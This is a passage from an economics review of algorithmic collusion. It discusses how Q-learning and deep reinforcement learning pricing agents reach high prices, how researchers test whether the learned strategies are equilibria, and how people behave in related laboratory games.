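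This example shows how the narrower rule keeps prices high. Suppose both firms charge 10 and earn 4 each. Each firm estimates the value of charging 10 at 5 and of charging 9 at only 3.4, because the last time it charged 9, its rival was cheaper and it sold nothing. In fact, a firm that charged 9 now would win all the customers and earn 7. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Asker and colleagues use, the estimates change as follows:

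| | Estimate for charging 10 | Estimate for charging 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 | 3.4 |
| After 5 rounds, updating only the price charged | 4.59 | 3.4 |
| After 5 rounds, updating both | 4.59 | 4.87 |

Under the narrower rule, the estimate for a price of 10 falls toward 4 and so stays above 3.4, which means neither firm tries 9 again. Under the fuller rule, both firms switch to 9, where they earn 3.5 each, and their estimate for 8 begins to rise toward 6. The firms keep cutting prices until undercutting is no longer profitable.

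Firms can get stuck at a price if sharing the market there earns more than they expect from any other price. This happens more easily at 10, where each earns 4, than at 3, where each earns 0.5. Asker and colleagues proved that under the narrower rule, firms can end up at any price on the menu with positive probability. Under the fuller rule, firms that ignore the future can settle only on a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game. Once the rival's price stops changing, a firm's estimates for all prices approach their true profits, so it would switch if another price earned more.

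These results seem to contradict those of Calvano and colleagues, whose impatient Q-learners ended close to the Nash price. Exploration may explain the difference. Asker and colleagues' firms try prices only because their initial estimates are too high, while Calvano and colleagues' firms choose at random for hundreds of thousands of rounds. When Asker and colleagues added 10,000 rounds of random exploration, the median price fell from about 8 with the least exploration to 4.15 with the most. Exploring for much longer might lower it further, but they did not test this.

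Adding competitors also reduced the share of runs that ended with prices above the single-round equilibrium, from 100% with two firms to 72% with three, 20% with four and 0.1% with ten. The share fell more slowly when the firms sold differentiated products, and was still 61% with six firms.

### Knowing that lower prices sell more

A firm that doesn't know its rival's price or the demand formula can still safely assume that a lower price would not have reduced its sales. If it sells one unit at a price of 6, it would have earned at least 3 by charging 5. If it sells nothing at 6, it would have earned nothing by charging 8. When Asker and colleagues added this reasoning to the narrower rule, final prices fell to between 2.03 and 3.84.

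When the firms had a discount factor of 0.95, a memory of last round's prices and a menu of 25 prices, the median price rose to 6.25 under the fuller rule and to 10 under the narrower one. By a new calculation, a grim trigger sustains a price of 10 at discount factors above about 0.5, so rational firms could charge these prices too.

The fuller rule no longer guarantees competition because a firm can calculate what undercutting would have earned in the current round, but not in later rounds. Those later earnings depend on a situation that no longer occurs, so the firm relies on an old estimate of them. If this estimate is low enough, the firm doesn't undercut, as if it expected punishment.

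Under the narrower rule, firms with memory but no concern for the future still ended at a median price of 8.75. Prices in this market can therefore rise most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level without threats.

Mitsch's divisions use a version of the narrower rule. If they knew how sales affect the price of the final product, they could calculate what each of the 11 stored investments would have earned. With equal costs, myopic divisions that always chose the investment with the highest estimate would then settle on an investment of 5, the single-round equilibrium for this menu. Patient divisions might still invest more, for the same reason that patient firms charge more.

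### Neural networks instead of tables

A Q-table keeps a separate estimate for each price, so learning that 1.60 earns a good profit does not update the estimate for 1.61. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers. Each adjustment changes the estimates for many prices and situations at once, which can make learning faster.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic in the main market of Calvano and colleagues. In this method, one network estimates the value of prices, another sets them, and the firm's choices stay partly random, mostly where it is unclear which prices work best. The firms reached collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learners. If a period is an hour, 50,000 periods still take almost six years.

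They also colluded less, with an average profit gain of about 30%, against 85% for the Q-learners. A new calculation puts the profit gain of two firms that pick random prices from the same range at about 50%, so a gain of 30% is not by itself evidence of coordination. Frick therefore forced firms to undercut their rivals for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases, compared with more than 95% for Calvano and colleagues' firms. In those cases, the rival typically lowered its price for one round and both firms then returned gradually to high prices. In most of the others, undercutting was only slightly profitable.

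*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares Q-tables with two deep reinforcement learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network and trains on random samples of its past experience. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the pricing strategy directly, in small steps. The table shows approximate profit gains when both firms used the same method. It also includes new calculations of the profit gain in each single-round equilibrium where both firms charge the same one of the 15 available prices.

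| Market | Single-round equilibria | Q-tables | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differing products | 0 or 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0 or 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0, 0.27 or 0.49 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

The DQN agents' gains of 0.3 were close to what rational firms could earn in a single round, since two firms that both charge the lowest positive price are in equilibrium with a gain of 0.27. Deng and colleagues instead read the DQN gains as a tendency toward prices above the competitive level. The tabular Q-learners in the market with limited capacity also had a gain in this range, but Deng and colleagues report that those firms charged prices near the monopoly price.

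Deng and colleagues suggest that Q-tables encourage collusion because a firm updates immediately after each round, while its rival's behavior has hardly changed, and so settles on high prices, and that DQN disrupts this pattern by training on random samples of old experience. That cannot be the whole explanation, because soft actor-critic also trains on stored experience and sometimes learns to collude. They also trained the Q-tables for a million rounds and the deep learners for only 100,000, so the deep learners may not have had enough time to raise their prices.

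PPO led to opposite results in two studies of the market with differing products. Deng and colleagues' firms ended near the Nash price. Frick reports that PPO firms reached a profit gain above 80% in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Deng and colleagues restricted PPO to 15 prices and did not tune its network, while Frick's firms could choose any price in a range. Neither study tests which of these differences matters.

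### A market with a closing date

Backward induction gives a more precise prediction when the market has a known final round. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) models two airlines that sell seats on the same route over 20 rounds, after which the planes leave and a new sale begins. The airlines see the previous round's prices and how many seats remain.

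As in the investment game with a known last round, cooperation should unravel from the last round backward, so rational airlines would charge the competitive price of 1.693 in every round, below the monopoly price of 1.925. The limited number of seats complicates this argument. Friedrich and colleagues prove that always charging the competitive price is an equilibrium, but they do not prove that it is the only one.

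The learners colluded anyway. Friedrich and colleagues average the two airlines' profit gains in a way that penalizes unequal gains. This average was 0.43 for PPO and 0.23 for DQN. In both cases the airlines first learned to compete while their rivals' choices were still mostly random, then raised their prices together as exploration declined.

The DQN airlines followed part of the rational argument. They raised prices during a sale and cut them near the end, when rivals could no longer punish undercutting, but they did not extend these cuts to earlier rounds. To do so, an airline would have to discover that its rival cuts prices in round 20, that cutting in round 19 is therefore better, that its rival makes the same discovery, and so on. Each step requires enough exploration to detect a small gain. Friedrich and colleagues found more collusion when sales lasted longer.

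The same airlines meet in thousands of sales, but they cannot deliberately punish each other in the next sale because they do not remember prices from earlier ones. Repeated sales can still affect learning, since each airline adapts to the same rival. When Friedrich and colleagues forced an airline to undercut during a sale, it broke even and its rival lost only 0.2% of its profit. The threat against undercutting was therefore just strong enough to remove any gain from this particular cut.

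### Traders who learn to be cautious

Traders in financial markets can also earn more by trading less aggressively, but they may not be able to see whether others do the same. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates several speculators who know what an asset is worth, noise traders who place random orders, and investors who ignore new information when they trade. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total order from speculators and noise traders.

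If the asset is undervalued, the speculators buy, but their orders push the price toward its true value and reduce everyone's profit. Each speculator bears only part of this loss, so they trade more than would maximize their joint profit. Colluding means trading less aggressively, just as firms collude by not undercutting each other's prices.

Rational speculators can sustain this with a price-trigger strategy, an idea from Green and Porter's 1984 work on cartels. They hold back as long as the price stays near its expected level, and trade competitively for a while if it moves too far. Dou and colleagues proved that such a subgame-perfect equilibrium can exist only if there is little noise and many investors ignore new information. The speculators must be able to tell from the price whether someone traded too much, but informed orders must not move the price so much that there is no profit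 left to protect.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learners whose memory holds only the last period's price and asset value. Where the collusive equilibrium exists, large price movements led the learners to trade aggressively, much as the theory predicts. Where that equilibrium doesn't exist, the learners still earned more than competitive profits, through a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity".

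This simplified example of the bias uses invented numbers. An aggressive order earns 10 or loses 4 with equal probability, for an average gain of 3. A cautious order earns 1 or 3, for an average of 2. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with the correct estimates of 3 and 2.

1. If the aggressive order loses 4, its estimate falls to 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5. The learner switches to the cautious order and stops collecting evidence that would correct the mistake.
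2. If the aggressive order earns 10 instead, its estimate rises to 6.5. The learner keeps using it, and the next loss reduces the estimate to 1.25, so it switches then.

The effects of bad luck therefore last longer than those of good luck. Exploration occasionally brings the learner back to the aggressive order, but one or two losses drive it away again. As exploration fades, the learner spends nearly all its time on the cautious order. A lower learning rate weakens the bias. At 0.05, it would take four losses in a row to push the estimate from 3 to below 2.

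The learners behave as if they were risk-averse, although they weren't programmed to be. Since all speculators make the same mistake, they all trade too little and profit from it. This outcome is a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are right about the results of the actions they take but can be wrong about those they never try. Dou and colleagues distinguish it from real price-trigger collusion by changing the conditions.

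| Change | Profits from price triggers | Profits from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less noise | Rise | Fall |
| More patient learners | Rise | Hardly change |
| Higher learning rate | Depends on exploration | Rise |

The bias might contribute to the underinvestment by Mitsch's patient buyer. The more the buyer invests, the more its profit depends on the supplier's unpredictable investment. In a new calculation for the lopsided case, one more unit of supplier investment is worth about 3.2 to a buyer that invests nothing and 5.6 to one that invests 33. However, the bias should also affect myopic buyers, which invest close to the second-best amount, so it is at most part of the explanation.

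### Dealers who cannot tell whether undercutting pays

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, studied dealers who quote prices to investors. In each round, a client asks two dealers for a price and either buys one share from the cheaper one or doesn't buy. Clients are more likely to buy when the share is worth a lot, which hurts the dealers. The competitive price covers the expected loss from these sales and leaves no profit. The dealers are Q-learners that serve a million clients. They remember nothing about earlier rounds and care only about the current client, so the competitive price is the only rational outcome.

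The dealers usually settled on the same price, well above the competitive one. Undercutting would have raised a dealer's profit on average, but a dealer that tries it may get a client who does not buy, or sell a share that turns out to be valuable. The dealer may then underestimate the profit from undercutting.

As prices fall, noisy profits make it harder for a dealer to learn that undercutting is profitable. Suppose two dealers share the market at a markup of 4 over the competitive price. A dealer that slightly undercuts the other doubles its sales and raises its profit by about 2 per client. At a markup of 1, the gain is only about 0.5. If profits are equally noisy in both cases, a dealer needs about 16 times as many trials to detect the smaller gain, because the number of trials needed grows with the square of the ratio of noise to gain. Exploration declines in the meantime, so prices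 stop falling before they reach the competitive level.

The explanation predicts several things that standard theory does not:

- Prices move closer to the competitive level as more dealers enter, although two rational dealers would be enough.
- A finer price menu can raise prices, because dealers spread their trials over more options.
- After training, dealers raise their prices when costs go up but do not lower them when costs go down. Higher costs reduce the estimate for the current price until another one looks better, while lower costs make the current price look even better.

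Colliard and colleagues observed all three in their simulations. Dealers also charged larger markups when clients' valuations varied more, and smaller ones when buyers were better informed, because profits were then less noisy. Mitsch's learners, by contrast, invested about the same when prices fluctuated more, possibly because they never stopped exploring and so could recover from bad luck.

### Would a rational firm choose the learner that colludes?

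A firm must also choose an algorithm. Frick describes an argument by den Boer and colleagues that treats this choice as a game in which firms first choose software, which then sets prices. To apply backward induction, one first works out the profits for each pair of algorithms, then checks whether either firm would switch.

Deng and colleagues' results for differing products allow a rough version of this calculation. They trained Q-tables against each other, then froze one and let a DQN firm compete against it. The frozen firm charged about 1.80, and the DQN firm learned to charge about 1.60. By the demand formula, these prices give the DQN firm a profit gain of about 1.2 and the frozen firm about 0, in line with the profits they report. The table shows a firm's own profit gain.

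| | Rival uses a Q-table | Rival uses DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a Q-table | 0.6 | 0 |
| Firm uses DQN | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. DQN is better whatever the rival uses, so both firms choose it and earn 0.1 instead of 0.6. Firms that choose once would therefore not choose the learner that colludes. The same can be true of an algorithm's settings. When Deng and colleagues gave two Q-learners different learning rates, the faster learner usually undercut the slower one and earned more.

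The calculation holds only if the rival's software stays fixed. If the firms can replace their software, they are playing a repeated game again, and switching to DQN may bring retaliation. With the profits in the table, a grim-trigger strategy can keep both firms on Q-tables at discount factors above about 0.55. The discount factor applies to the time a firm takes to notice that it is losing customers and change its software, which could be months. A firm would have to be fairly patient over that period.

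A rival that keeps learning can also make switching unattractive. Colliard and colleagues let dealers choose their learning and exploration rates, and neither dealer gained by exploring longer than in the main experiment. A dealer that explores longer loses money by spending more time on bad prices. Exploring also helps it discover that undercutting is profitable, but the rival eventually lowers its price too, leaving both worse off. A rational dealer can therefore prefer an algorithm that learns less.

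Dou and colleagues let their speculators learn both how much to trade and which learning rate to use. The speculators often settled on higher rates, which make learning less accurate, although each could have earned more by switching to a lower rate while the others kept theirs. Dou and colleagues argue that if one speculator switched, the others would be pushed to switch too, until hardly any profit was left. But the speculators chose their learning rates by Q-learning, so they may have kept the higher rates because of the same bias that made them trade too little.

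## Tests of whether learned pricing strategies are equilibria

Economists can calculate exactly whether two trained Q-learning firms are in equilibrium, because the finished Q-tables contain their full strategies. About half of the pairs in Calvano and colleagues (2020) passed this check. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) ran a stricter check on 1,024 pairs, and only one passed.

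### Freezing the strategies

The tester switches off learning and exploration for both firms. The rival then follows a fixed rule that turns last round's prices into its next price. Write ρ(*s*) for the price it charges in situation *s*. The most a firm can earn from that situation onward, *V*(*s*), satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_p\left[\pi(p,\rho(s)) + \delta\,V(p,\rho(s))\right]$$

With 15 prices and one-period memory there are 225 of these equations, and a computer can solve them exactly. The best-response gain is *V*(*s*) minus what the firm earns by following its own frozen strategy. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium if this gain is zero for both firms in the situations that settled play reaches, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is zero for both firms in all 225 situations.

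Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel give a small example in the 2022 version of *Artificial Collusion*. They reduce Calvano and colleagues' market to two prices, the monopoly price ("high") and the Nash price ("low"). Each firm earns 0.338 a round if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. A firm that undercuts alone earns 0.368 and leaves its rival with 0.118. Suppose the firms have learned these strategies:

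| Last round | Firm A charges | Firm B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged high | High | High |
| Only A charged low | Low | Low |
| Only B charged low | High | High |
| Both charged low | High | High |

If a tester forces A to undercut once, A earns 0.368, then both firms charge the low price for a round and return to high prices. A loses money on the cut at any discount factor above 0.27. The strategies are not an equilibrium, although this pattern resembles punishment followed by forgiveness. A never reacts when B undercuts, so B could earn 9% more by charging the low price in every round.

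Forcing B to undercut would have exposed the problem here. With more prices, the mistakes can be harder to find.

The tester also needs a discount factor, which should be the one the learners used. Frick's learners maximize average profit and have no discount factor, so Frick had to choose one for the test. A lower discount factor makes more price cuts look profitable.

### Calvano and colleagues' own check

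In their main version, 50.5% of sessions passed as Nash equilibria. Pairs that settled on constant prices did best.

| Settled play | Share of sessions | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prices | 64% | 67% |
| Cycle of two rounds | 24% | 29% |
| Longer cycles | 12% | 2.5% |

The failures looked minor. On average, a firm lost 0.2% of its profit by not playing its best reply on path, often only because the best price fell between two available prices. Across all 225 situations the average loss was 1.8%, although very few pairs played best replies in every situation, as subgame perfection requires. Equilibrium was rarer when one firm entered and left the market at random, occurring in fewer than 10% of those sessions.

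The sessions that passed the equilibrium test had an average profit gain of 85.4%, compared with 84.9% for all sessions, so high prices did not come mainly from the sessions that failed. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the trained firms.

### One price cut or a whole plan

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso came to the opposite conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same market for two million rounds each. The average collusion index was 0.668, which corresponds to a price of about 1.78.

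The first test was the usual one-round forced price cut, which was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. On average, the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 afterward.

They then solved the full equations. With the partner's strategy held fixed, the best strategy earned 17.5% more than the learned one on average, and 93.7% more in the most extreme case. Only 124 of the 2,048 strategies were exact best replies, and only one pair had both firms playing exact best replies.

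A gain of 17.5% is large for this market, since the demand formula implies that a firm would earn only 10% more by permanently undercutting a rival whose price stayed at 1.78. The best plans therefore probably often lead the rival to raise its price before taking advantage of it.

In an invented example with three prices, a firm can pass the one-cut test and still miss a profitable plan. Firm A earns 10 a round when both firms charge the high price. When its rival charges the high price, Firm A earns 12 at the middle price and 11 at the low price. If both charge the low price, it earns 5.

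| Last round | Firm A charges | Firm B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A middle, B high | Low | Low |
| A low, B high | Middle | High |
| Both low | High | High |

- If A charges the middle price once and then follows its old strategy, it earns 12 and then 5, instead of 10 and 10.
- If A charges the low price once and then follows its old strategy, it earns 11, 12 and 5, instead of three rounds of 10.
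- If A charges the low price in every round, it earns 11 forever, because B never reacts to that price.

Both single cuts lower A's profit, but the permanent cut raises it by 10%. The single-cut test misses this gain because after each cut A returns to its old strategy, which responds to a low price by choosing the middle price and triggers B's punishment.

A strategy is optimal if no single change improves it in any situation, including off-path ones, so testing only the usual prices is not enough. Off-path mistakes can also look small. At a discount factor of 0.95, A's choice in the third row earns it only about 1.4% less than the best single change would.

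A plan that corrects a small mistake in every round can gain much more than a single correction does. At the same discount factor, a correction worth 1.8% of discounted profit would add up to 36% if repeated in every round. Calvano and colleagues' average loss of 1.8% across all situations is therefore compatible with the much larger gain that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think Calvano and colleagues' check measured the value of a single change, assuming the firm then returned to its own strategy. The 2020 article describes a system of linear equations, which fits this reading because the equations are linear only if the firm's future choices are fixed. If the reading is right, 50.5% is the share of sessions in which no single change on path would be profitable, and the share in true Nash equilibrium is lower.

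Differences in training also explain part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after a fixed number of rounds and restarted play from random prices every 10,000 rounds. When they retrained five pairs until the strategies stopped changing, the stopping rule Calvano and colleagues used, the average best-response gain fell to 10.4%, and the one-round price cut was unprofitable in all five. Five pairs are too few to estimate how often such learners reach an exact equilibrium, but running the full calculation on a thousand such sessions would be enough.

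A tester who cannot read a firm's strategy can instead estimate the gain from deviating. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* proposes retraining one algorithm while its rivals' strategies stay fixed. If the rivals are not pricing competitively, the retrained algorithm learns to exploit them, and its new strategy is more complicated than a single price cut.

The results below come from different games, so they are only roughly comparable.

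| Study | Prices on the menu | What the pair had to pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Collusion* | 2 | Best replies in every situation | 47% |
| Klein, firms taking turns | 7 | Best replies to each other | 67% |
| Calvano and colleagues | 15 | Best replies on path, probably against single changes only | 50.5% |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 15 | Best replies against any plan, starting from settled play | 0.1% |

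Larger price menus give a rival more unusual situations to exploit, which may be one reason Klein's firms almost never reached an equilibrium when they had 25 prices to choose from.

### Punishment or a return to habit

A price war after a forced price cut may not be punishment for undercutting. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) finds that a price war also follows when a tester forces one firm to raise its price. Some pairs of agents settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punished deviations from those outcomes.

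Lopes de Moraes and De Losso saw the same response when they forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price, to about 1.51 on average, and both prices then returned to normal. A firm has no obvious reason to deter a rival from charging more, since the firm gains customers when the rival's price rises.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that grim trigger also punishes price increases, because it reverts to the Nash price after any departure from the agreed one. They are right that this is compatible with equilibrium, because once both firms expect a price war, each does best to join it, whatever started it. Epivent and Lambin also accept that such strategies can occur in equilibrium. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*,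 therefore go too far when they call punishing price increases inconsistent with any rational collusive strategy. But Calvano and colleagues admit that they find it puzzling that learners would discover such a rule by trial and error.

The return to high prices is weak evidence too. Once the two strategies are frozen, each pair of prices determines the next, so play must eventually repeat itself. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of agents, all 225 possible price pairs led to the same fixed prices or the same cycle, so prices had to return whatever the tester did. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled Q-tables with random numbers, prices still returned in 70% of trials, but took an average of 14 rounds instead of 5.

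These patterns do not rule out an equilibrium either. In the two-price game, two firms that play win-stay lose-shift (charging the high price only if both charged the same price last round) also return to high prices from every situation, and they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the discount factor is above 0.27. Only the best-response gain distinguishes such a pair from the faulty pair in the first example.

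### New partners

Calvano and colleagues also gave their trained firms new partners. They switched off random exploration but let the firms continue to update their Q-values. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the firms had first taken to learn. It recovered fully if they switched exploration back on.

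Collusion does not recover when learning is switched off. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn paired strategies from separate training runs and found that, on average, they returned to Nash play in a version with 20 prices. Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that each firm had adapted too closely to its training partner. Collusion survived the change of partner better when each firm could remember only its own last price.

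Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the exercise with 2,000 random pairings of their frozen firms, and the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both firms came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so a shared price was not enough to keep the index high.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each trained firm against a program that played grim trigger, starting from cooperative prices. Within four rounds, 77% of the firms undercut the program and set off permanent punishment. The firms' Q-tables could have held better strategies, since the researchers wrote both grim trigger and a more forgiving rule into tables of the same size.

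This is good evidence that the firms do not have a general strategy for cooperating. It is weak evidence about whether the original pairs were in equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy only has to be a best reply to the partner's actual strategy. Strategies from different equilibria can fail to cooperate with each other. In the two-price game, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are each subgame-perfect when both firms use the same one. But if a grim trigger firm meets a win-stay lose-shift firm after a round of low prices, the win-stay lose-shift firm keeps raising its price and cutting it again, while the grim trigger firm never raises its own.

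The same caution applies to another part of the audit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared each firm's response to its rival's last price with the single-round best response, and found an average rank correlation of only 0.18. But a new calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.1 for grim trigger at a price of 1.78, because that strategy charges the Nash price after every rival price except one.

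### Genuine or spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues (2023) call collusion genuine if firms keep prices high because they expect retaliation, and spurious if they are missing a chance to earn more. They argue that which type arises depends partly on how the learners explore.

They tested this with two firms that sold identical products. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2. The firms had no memory, so they could not threaten each other. Firms that explored by choosing prices at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Firms that explored only because their initial Q-values were too high settled on much higher prices.

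With a one-period memory, the two groups still differed when the discount factor was close to zero. The firms that explored randomly charged high prices only when they were patient, and in that case they punished forced price cuts. This supports the earlier suggestion that Asker and colleagues' impatient firms charged high prices because they explored too little. It also casts doubt on the nearly perfect collusion that Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 for learners with high initial values and no random exploration, because those learners, though patient, explored in the way that produces high prices even without threats.

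Den Boer and colleagues doubt that random exploration is enough. In 1,000 runs of their two-price game, 41% ended with both firms playing win-stay lose-shift, 2.4% with grim trigger and 3.6% with both always charging the low price. The other 53% did not end in an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices came from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium.

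Their explanation is partly timing. Punishing a rival is pointless while it often chooses at random. At a discount factor of 0.95, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium only once the exploration rate falls below 52%, and win-stay lose-shift only below 29%. By then, most firms prefer the low price. Two firms can discover that mutual high prices are profitable only if both try the high price in the same round, and the chance of this shrinks with the square of the exploration rate. It falls from about 2% when win-stay lose-shift becomes possible to less than 0.01% some 28,000 rounds later. Slower declines in exploration raised the share of collusive equilibria to about 55%, while the fastest decline cut it to 1%.

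They also argue that economists should test the choice of algorithm itself and count the profits that firms earn while learning. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for at least 99.9% of a firm's discounted profit, and these learners take much longer than that to settle. Den Boer and colleagues let Q-learners compete with Exp3, a simple algorithm that chooses prices more often if they have earned well and has no memory of the rival's prices. The table shows the row firm's discounted profit over the whole run at a discount factor of 0.9999, scaled so that 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

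| | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Firm uses Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, like the earlier choice between Q-tables and DQN. At a discount factor of 0.95, all four payoffs are about 0.5, because the agents don't have time to learn and choosing prices at random from this menu already earns that much.

Even so, firms that already use Q-learning may be in an equilibrium of the pricing game, and testing that requires the frozen strategies.

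Tests have produced little evidence on whether learned pricing strategies are equilibria. Pai and colleagues list nine studies of learning firms, six of which forced a firm to change its price. They conclude that very few show that deviating lowers a firm's discounted profit, which they consider the proper standard. Even a study that meets this standard for a single price cut may miss a profitable series of price changes.

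Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence in their pairs incomplete, which seems fair. The pairs deter a single undercut, as genuine collusion requires, but both firms overlook better plans, as in spurious collusion. The high prices therefore depend partly on the rival's reaction and partly on the firms' failure to optimize.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that these pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, the concept that Dou and colleagues apply to their speculators. In such an equilibrium, each firm plays its best reply to beliefs that are correct along the path of play but untested elsewhere. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but the converse does not hold.

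Firm B in the first example could be in this position. At a discount factor of 0.95, B has correctly learned that charging the high price forever is worth 6.75. Undercutting forever is worth 7.36, but B will not undercut if it estimates that the situation after an undercut is worth less than 6.72. It might have learned such an estimate because A often charged low prices in that situation earlier in training. Once exploration has ended, B never undercuts, so it never corrects the estimate.

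Chica and colleagues' fixed points have the same structure, because only the Q-values of preferred prices have to be correct. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso offer the label as an interpretation but have not proved that it applies.

Their summary that deviation is never tried is not quite right for single price cuts. Between rounds 1 million and 1.5 million of Calvano and colleagues' main version, a firm still makes about 4,000 random choices, or about 260 for each price. If play has mostly settled by then, the firm has plenty of chances to learn that a single cut is unprofitable, but far fewer to learn what to do next in each of the many unusual situations that a cut can lead to. This would explain why the firms are nearly right about single cuts and wrong about longer plans.

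Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether larger menus, which spread the same experience over more situations, weaken coordination. They held training at two million rounds:

| Prices on the menu | Cells in each Q-table | Average updates per cell | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 593 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1 million | 2 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8 million | 0.25 | 0.23 |

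They take the decline as support for their account. But the learners with the largest menus may have learned very little. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which den Boer and colleagues calculate is the best price on the 15-price menu against a rival who chooses at random. Calvano and colleagues set their initial Q-values by assuming such a rival. If these learners started from the same values, they may never have moved far from them. The results also hardly differed between pairs with 100 and 200 prices, as expected if all of them were still following their starting values. Calvano and colleagues' firms, which played until their strategies settled, still had a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

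Measuring the best-response gain could also help explain why Mitsch's patient divisions invest so much when costs are equal. If both divisions invest 10 only because they got stuck there, and neither reacts to the other, a division could gain nearly 14% by switching to its best reply in every round. If threats instead sustained the investments in an equilibrium, the gain would be zero. Because Mitsch's divisions never stop exploring, a tester would first have to decide whether to freeze their choice probabilities or only their preferred investments.

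## Evidence from people and from markets

Mitsch leaves open whether fuzzy Q-learning resembles the way people decide. If it does, the simulations apply to managers as well as software. Laboratory experiments show what people do in similar games, and in some of them people share a market with trained Q-learners.

### People and the hold-up problem

In one laboratory hold-up game, a seller can spend 60 kronor to create a gain of 100. A buyer then proposes a division, which the seller accepts or refuses. Backward induction predicts that the buyer will offer 1, leaving the seller with a loss of 59, so the seller should never invest. Some sellers invested anyway, and buyers often offered 80, which splits the net gain of 40 equally. Most sellers who invested made a profit, although they lost 13 on average.

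Sellers invested more when one side could send a message beforehand. Subgame perfection treats promises and threats as empty, but buyers who promised a fair offer always kept their word. Sellers who threatened to refuse low offers mostly behaved as the theory predicts, rarely refusing when a buyer made one.

The prediction is less clear if the two sides bargain on equal terms. In *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2004), one person could invest, and then both named a demand at the same time. Without communication, investment was low and the demands often failed to match. Although this looks like the hold-up problem, it doesn't confirm a prediction, because the game has many subgame-perfect equilibria, including some in which the investor recovers the cost and invests. The participants had trouble coordinating on an equilibrium, and when they succeeded, they mostly chose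 a "fair" division.

In Hoppe and Schmitz's *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, 490 participants played a game in which an investment benefits only the investor's partner and the two sides can renegotiate. Under standard theory, contracts are useless in this setting, but participants invested significantly more when they had an option contract.

The best-known test of investment without a contract is the 1995 trust experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe. An investor with $10 could send any part of it to an anonymous stranger. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the stranger decided how much to return. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium nobody sends anything, but 30 of 32 investors sent money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66.

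Zheng and colleagues' Q-learners also came to invest and repay, but only if they were patient, learned slowly and met the same partner thousands of times. The people in the 1995 experiment met once, so repeated play with that partner cannot explain why they invested. An untrained Q-learner might also send money to a stranger, but only because it was choosing at random.

### Do learning models predict people better than equilibrium?

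In 1998, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth tested reinforcement learning and equilibrium predictions against experiments of at least 100 rounds, using games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomize. A reinforcement model with one adjustable parameter predicted people's choices better than the equilibrium did. This is good evidence for simple reinforcement learning in such games but little evidence about Mitsch's patient learners, because models of this kind give no weight to future rounds.

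*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared people and Q-learners in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who defected alone earned 50 and the other earned 12. Each earned 25 if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated, depending on the version of the game. The discount factor was between 0.5 and 0.95, and for people it was the chance that the game would continue for another round. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people cooperated than Q-learners in four of the twelve combinations of cooperation payoff and discount factor.

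| Discount factor | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Gap with standard exploration | Gap with 50 times more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
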